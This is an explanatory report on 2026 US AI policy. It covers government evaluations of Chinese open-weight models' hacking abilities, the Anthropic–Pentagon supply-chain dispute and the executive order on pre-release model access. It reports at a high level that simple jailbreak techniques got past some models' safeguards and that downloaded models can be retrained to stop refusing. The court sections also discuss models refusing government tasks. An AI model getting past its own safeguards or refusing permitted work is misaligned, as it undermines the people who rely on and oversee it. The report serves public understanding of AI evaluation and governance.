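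Poor installation can also make a downloaded model look worse than it is. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which is good evidence that the model was running properly, at least for answering questions. Long tasks also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools, and CAISI acknowledged that its scores on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It gave every model the same kind of software and limits, so its rankings are probably more reliable than the individual scores.

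The cost comparison had reversed since September. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this result even though it favoured a Chinese company, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it chooses its findings to suit the Commerce Secretary.

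### The cyber tests of summer 2026

From July 2026, CAISI's reports focused more on hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking, so the gap was about six months overall and four months in hacking. Its results on safeguards and security were mixed.

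Groups outside the US government have reached similar estimates by their own methods, which provides a useful check on CAISI's. UK AISI, the British institute, found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on other tests, a gap of four to seven months. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

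The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of task. The first was ExploitBench, in which a model has to build working attacks for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

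The second task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access.

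The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open. The institutes also tested the closed American models with the public versions' safeguards switched off, whereas Kimi K3 attempted all the attacks despite its safeguards. The difference between what ordinary users could get from the American models and from Kimi K3 was therefore smaller than the difference in their scores, and for some requests Kimi K3 may have been more useful to an attacker.

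CAISI published its most recent evaluation of a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own simulated tests for Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its comparison with Claude should be treated with some caution, but CAISI's finding and Epoch AI's ranking both support its view that GLM-5.3 is a strong hacking tool.

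### What a test after release can do

When testers find a serious fault in a closed model, the company can correct it for every user by changing the version on its servers. It can also watch for abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this for a model that people have already downloaded. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and acknowledged that it could not control the model's use once the weights were public.

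Safeguards inside an open-weight model also offer weak protection, because a user who runs the model on their own computers can remove filters or retrain it to stop refusing. CAISI made this point about GLM-5.2. A high refusal rate might deter a casual user, but it would only briefly delay a criminal group with some technical skill. For such models, test results showing what the model can do without safeguards are more important than its refusal rate.

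CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's weights were released, and its GLM-5.3 assessment about three weeks after release. But the institutes published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, so their warning came while the company could still have changed its plans.

Tests after release are more useful to the people who choose or defend software. A bank can decide not to build an agent on a model that is easy to hijack, or can limit what the agent can access. Federal buyers may also benefit, since CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate models for USAi, which offers AI tools to agencies (NIST).

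Defenders can also use estimates of the lag to judge roughly how long they have before downloadable models catch up. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With a lag of four to seven months, defenders could expect similar ability in downloadable models between August and November. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and by late September Fasano and colleagues were comparing its ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had used the interval to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

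## January to December 2026: the dispute over "any lawful use" of AI by the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which includes a detailed chronology of the dispute. By then Pentagon staff were also using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

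These customers had to accept a usage policy, a list of things they agree not to do with a model. The law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that such policies are common among AI suppliers. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited what Anthropic called "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

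At first the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026.

### The demand

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

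Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then extended the demand to every supplier. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He gave the order in a subsection on "responsible AI", under a heading that ended "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

An "any lawful use" term removes the supplier's own rules from the contract. Only legal limits remain, and in practice the Pentagon's lawyers decide first what the law allows. This matters for autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 does not ban them, so Anthropic's prohibition was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without the supplier's agreement, which it would need to change a contract.

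Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. On weapons, he objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models could remove that objection, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance. He argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

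The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to letting a supplier decide. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer facing an incoming attack could hardly do that. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

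The distrust grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Media reports in the court record suggested that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the capture, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about an operation had created "material doubts" over whether the company would disable its software. However, he identified no action by Anthropic to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

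### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

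These threats are hard to reconcile. The Pentagon should want to remove a supplier whose product endangers national security, but using the Act would have meant treating Claude as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then went further, barring any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped a company that made army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

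Civilian agencies complied within days. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the government's nuclear weapons programmes, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

The formal designation was dated 3 March and reached Anthropic the next day. Michael had justified it in a four-page memorandum, arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which makes it hard to believe that he considered Anthropic a likely saboteur.

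### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a supplier from government technology contracts. According to Lawfare, only one earlier use of either law had been publicly reported. Anthropic had to challenge his use of the two laws in different courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive review of decisions under the later one. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

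| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Less intrusive measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | Same |
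| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon won 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the government appealed within a week (Anthropic court filing, 2026).

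Lin's final ruling depended largely on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. The government had alleged a backdoor, but it offered no evidence of one and dropped most of the argument. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change a deployed model or switch it off. To alter Claude's behaviour, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before anyone used it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can fully explain.

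The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, and the evidence for it was mainly the company's public criticism. The Northern District of California held that Trump and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a hearing before they acted, and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The court also noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

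Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

### The appeals court's reasoning

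On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court also asked both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, the law firm Jones Walker reported. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

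In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

The legal question was whether training of that kind counts as "manipulating" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas gave both verbs their broad dictionary meanings, so "manipulate" can simply mean to control skilfully. On that reading, the supplier's motive is irrelevant. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

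This reading also let the majority reach its conclusion even though Anthropic had no backdoor. Even if Anthropic cannot change a deployed model, it shapes each new version, which the Pentagon will need. Lin had considered the same process but gave more weight to the Pentagon's chance to test each replacement. Testing works well against obvious refusals, which testers can look for, but is less effective against a refusal that appears only in a rare battlefield situation.

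The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. Anthropic had received no advance notice, but the majority reasoned that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic the supporting documents on 19 March and refused to reconsider on 3 June. In the majority's view, Hegseth did not have to examine every use of Claude by every contractor before making "a clean break". The majority rejected the free speech argument because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation.

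Either motive is possible. Hegseth tied the deadline only to the contract term, which supports the majority's view. But Anthropic's refusal of that term does not explain why he tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, or why Michael counted press coverage as a security risk. Only Lin had to rule on the wider ban on contractors' purchases, which partly explains why the courts reached different results. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in section 3252.

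Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only subversion by deceit. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

Henderson's warning is persuasive. Every major American developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition any of them could be a supply-chain risk. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable, but the majority demanded little proof of the second finding. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar objection for the technology industry, which had backed Anthropic in court. It argues that the ruling lets the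 Pentagon use a law against foreign cyber espionage to coerce its own suppliers.

### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked both the original panel and the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling on 13 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). It argued in the petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supported the company's reading of the law, arguing that the wording Congress used refers to different threats from those the majority identified using dictionary definitions.

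The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an argument they could adopt.

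The section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain for now. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business because it struck down the section 3252 designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the Pentagon's action has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

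The government has meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. Starting in April, officials discussed uses of the company's Mythos model, and Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused them both of lying about it in a memo to staff that The Information published, according to the federal district court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so Amodei's description is weak evidence of what the deal contains.

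Still, to judge any such agreement, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI can keep a safeguard that the Pentagon wants removed. That power would give OpenAI some of the control that Hegseth refused to give Anthropic, whereas a safeguard that the Pentagon can have removed whenever its lawyers call a use legal adds little to the law. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

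### Limits in contracts, models and law

The usage policy for Claude Gov was a contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Both parties can see such a limit, and a lawyer can argue about its wording before anyone relies on it. It also cannot interrupt an operation. But a supplier that cannot see classified prompts will learn of a breach only if somebody tells it, and even then it can do little except complain, sue or stop supplying new models.

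A model with built-in limits can refuse a request without anyone monitoring its use. But the model has only the text it is given, which may not show who is asking or why. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Waiting for such a fix is tolerable in an office but could be fatal in combat, and Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down during operations. Built-in limits can also let through requests they should block, as CAISI and UK AISI showed when they got past models' safeguards.

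The appeals court's majority treated the limits in the contract and the limits trained into Claude as parts of one risk. But the terms Hegseth wanted removed were contractual, and removing them would not have changed how Claude was trained. If the Pentagon was worried about refusals in battle, it would have done better to demand tests of the model or a version with fewer trained restrictions. Claude Gov already lacked the commercial version's ability to intervene when it detected harmful activity.

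Existing law binds the government whichever model it buys. Elected legislators write statutes, and a company cannot give them up to win a contract. But Congress is slow, and secrecy makes both statutes and executive policies hard to enforce.

### Who should decide

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a President, and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but nobody elected Amodei. A military that buys from five suppliers could face five lists of forbidden uses, each of which could change with the company's leadership. A supplier with different politics might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying after the April ruling that "operational control" belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department.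 Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

Anthropic can reply that it never tried to make those decisions. It declined to sell a product for two purposes and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company that trained a model also has better evidence than most customers about how the model fails. If an engineering firm says that its bridge cannot carry tanks, the army may hire another firm, but it gains nothing by calling the first one a saboteur. This comparison fits autonomous weapons well but surveillance less well, because Anthropic's objection to surveillance was partly moral.

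A hypothetical case shows where each argument is stronger. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit wants to find foreign spies who watch military bases. It buys a year of location records for 10 million American phones from a data broker, and its lawyers conclude that both the purchase and the search are legal. At half an hour per phone, analysts would need 5 million hours to review the records, about a year's work for 2,500 people, so the unit would normally have to choose a few suspects first. With an AI model, it can examine everyone, and it would also learn who visits a clinic, a mosque or a union office.

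An "any lawful use" contract permits the search. Anthropic's terms would probably prohibit it as mass surveillance, but the company could not see it happening. A restriction trained into the model might fail because the unit could submit one phone's records at a time, and no single request would look like mass surveillance. The restriction might also block a legitimate search for one known spy.

The government has a strong case for searching for the known spy, because its officials know about the threat and a supplier that has seen none of the intelligence is badly placed to overrule them. Its case for searching the records of the other 10 million people is weaker. If legislators allowed the purchase of such records when nobody had the staff to study them all, the search may be legal without any elected body having decided that it should happen. Anthropic's refusal forces someone to consider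 whether it should. But the refusal protects nobody if the unit can run the same search with a competitor's model, so a dependable limit would have to come from Congress and apply to the unit itself.

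## April to June 2026: the order asking for access before release

On 7 April 2026, twelve days after Judge Lin first blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before others had similar models. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine such models before release.

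### What Mythos could do

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described Anthropic's own tests. When a user told it to, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working attack by morning.

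Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, the new model produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, and attributed these abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, any developer that builds a better general model may also unintentionally build a better hacking tool.

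Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some findings, which will let others confirm later that it had them in April. Security contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

The British government's AI Security Institute provided a more independent check. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reported that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a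 second simulation, of an industrial control system. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A government that had tested only the April version would have underestimated the model.

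Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that they pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a good argument against treating Mythos as unique, but a weaker one that such abilities are harmless, because serious attacks take time to prepare and victims may not notice them for months.

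### The change of mind in Washington

The administration had spent its first year removing Biden's AI rules. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes this change of course mainly to Mythos and GPT-5.5. The timing supports this, but Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said that a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local government was already under way before Mythos. The administration had also made large cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, so it had fewer people to deal with a wave of attacks.

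Officials disagreed about how far the order should go. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that developers might release future models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft order would not require government approval.

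According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to do it themselves. Kahn noted that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the security agencies' advanced cyber skills.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

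On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release and do related research. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce.

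CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It did not name the models or give the results, and the few evaluations it has published are mostly of Chinese models. In the announcement, CAISI also did not say how long it gets with a model or, apart from a reference to "voluntary product improvements", what happens when it finds a serious problem.

Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Removing the page did not by itself cancel the agreements, but it left companies and the public less sure who was in charge of testing.

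### The benchmark and the threshold

In section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump gave the main tasks to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult several White House officials and the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had the agreements with the companies.

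These officials had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order.

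The threshold depends on what a model can do, so it avoids the main weakness of the threshold in Biden's order, which was based on a count of computing operations. But a developer that does not know the new threshold cannot tell in advance whether its model will cross it.

The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Pentagon. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, designating a particular model, or both. Either way, an intelligence agency makes the final decision, and the order gives developers no way to appeal.

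### Access, partners and the clearinghouse

The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers that lets a company ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.

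The 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to its partners, although news reports often described it as ending at public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that public release usually comes later, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered the government two days would be within the terms of the order.

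The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The order lists secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure as the purposes of early access, but it sets no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for settling disagreements. A bank or software company chosen as a partner can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool, while a competitor has to wait. According to Kahn, the White House had already blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, citing national security.

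In section 2, Trump told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, which companies can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws, confirms that the flaws are real, and helps decide which to repair first and how to distribute the repairs. Anthropic's results show why this could help. If five companies search the same program with similar models, its maintainers may receive five reports of one bug while a worse one goes unrepaired.

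The Treasury's leading role puzzled some people in the industry. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that one source said it was unclear what expertise the department had. The Treasury may have received the role partly because its secretary, Scott Bessent, had been leading much of the response to Mythos. Funding is also a difficulty, since the department had not specifically asked for money for a clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

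### The clause on licensing

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House also said on social media that it was not conducting "AI model oversight", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

The clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority to require a licence. They keep the powers they have under other laws, and Trump or a successor could replace the clause with a new order. The Congressional Research Service noted that by July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.

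### Deadlines

| Due | Task | In the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 | Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems |
| 2 July 2026 | Prioritise the defence of the Pentagon's systems | Secretary of War |
| 2 July 2026 | Issue binding directives for civilian federal systems; extend defensive tools to states, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities | CISA |
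| 2 July 2026 | Form the clearinghouse | Treasury |
| 2 July 2026 | Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | OMB |
| 1 August 2026 | Create the classified benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| 1 August 2026 | Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| 1 August 2026 | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management |
| None | Prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General |

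The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The May draft and the argument over 90 days

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, with technology executives present. He called off the signing hours beforehand, after speaking with his former AI adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

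Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full draft, which is nearly identical to the signed order. Trump's aides cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce above the director of NIST in the list of officials to consult. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pressed for language like the order's clause on licensing. That clause was already in the draft, so they did not gain it by stopping the May signing.

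Gold and Holmes reported for CNN, in *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I*, that some of the companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. Sacks secured the cut to 30 days and kept the framework voluntary, while others pressed to make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system even in the 90-day draft. But Musk lobbied against the draft about two weeks after xAI's testing agreement with CAISI became public, so he evidently did not object to all government testing.

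Outside the government, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had signed a letter calling for the government to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters for the Future of Life Institute, 87% said the government should be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so its poll may overstate support, but most Republican voters probably do hold this view.

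WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order. They met on 1 June with Sacks on the phone, and Trump approved the text that night because he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients of the lobbying firm BGR, former Vance counsel Sean Cooksey wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war". That seems right about the text, but the cut to 30 days was a real change.

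The best downloadable Chinese models have recently been about four to seven months behind closed American ones in hacking. If a 90-day review delayed each American release and Chinese developers kept their own pace, the gap between releases would shrink to one to four months. A 30-day review would leave a gap of three to six months. This supports Sacks's worry about competition, but the delay would not make the American models less capable, and defenders could use them in the meantime.

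### A model goes through the procedure

Suppose an American company finishes a model that performs about as well as Mythos in the company's own hacking tests. The nine days allowed here for the benchmark are a guess, because the order sets no time limit for it. The month given to the partners is also a guess.

| Day | What happens | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company asks whether the model is covered | Yes, it does not have to ask |
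| 2–10 | Officials run the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director designates the model | Yes, by refusing to provide the model |
| 11–40 | Government specialists use the model, under confidentiality terms | Yes, or it can offer fewer days |
| 30 | The company and officials agree on 15 partners, including two banks and a maker of water-treatment software | Yes, it can choose partners alone |
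| 41 | The partners receive the model and start repairing their software | The company sets the date |
| 71 | The company releases the model to the public | The company sets the date |

With a full 90-day review, the partners would have received the model on day 101 and the public on day 131. With a 14-day review, those dates would have been day 25 and day 55.

Suppose that on day 35 the specialists find that the model can break into the control software of most water utilities. They can warn the software's maker through the clearinghouse and ask the model's developer to wait, but the order specifies no further steps. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported before the planned May signing that the draft postponed the question of what to do next, and the signed text does not answer it either. The developer could add safeguards, delay the public release, or go ahead with it on day 71.

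In practice, a company might find it hard to refuse. Most large developers want government contracts, and the Pentagon had recently excluded Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms. A company that released a model against the NSA's advice would also struggle to defend its decision if criminals then used the model to attack a hospital. These pressures are weaker for a developer that sells little to the government.

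### Early assessments

The main argument for a voluntary scheme is speed. Trump could create one in 60 days, while a compulsory one would probably need a statute and might face lawsuits. Leading developers were already giving CAISI their models, so the order mainly added the NSA's expertise and a way to warn the owners of vulnerable systems. The Congressional Research Service told Congress that early access could help agencies find flaws and possible misuse sooner. BGR called the framework "a workable starting point".

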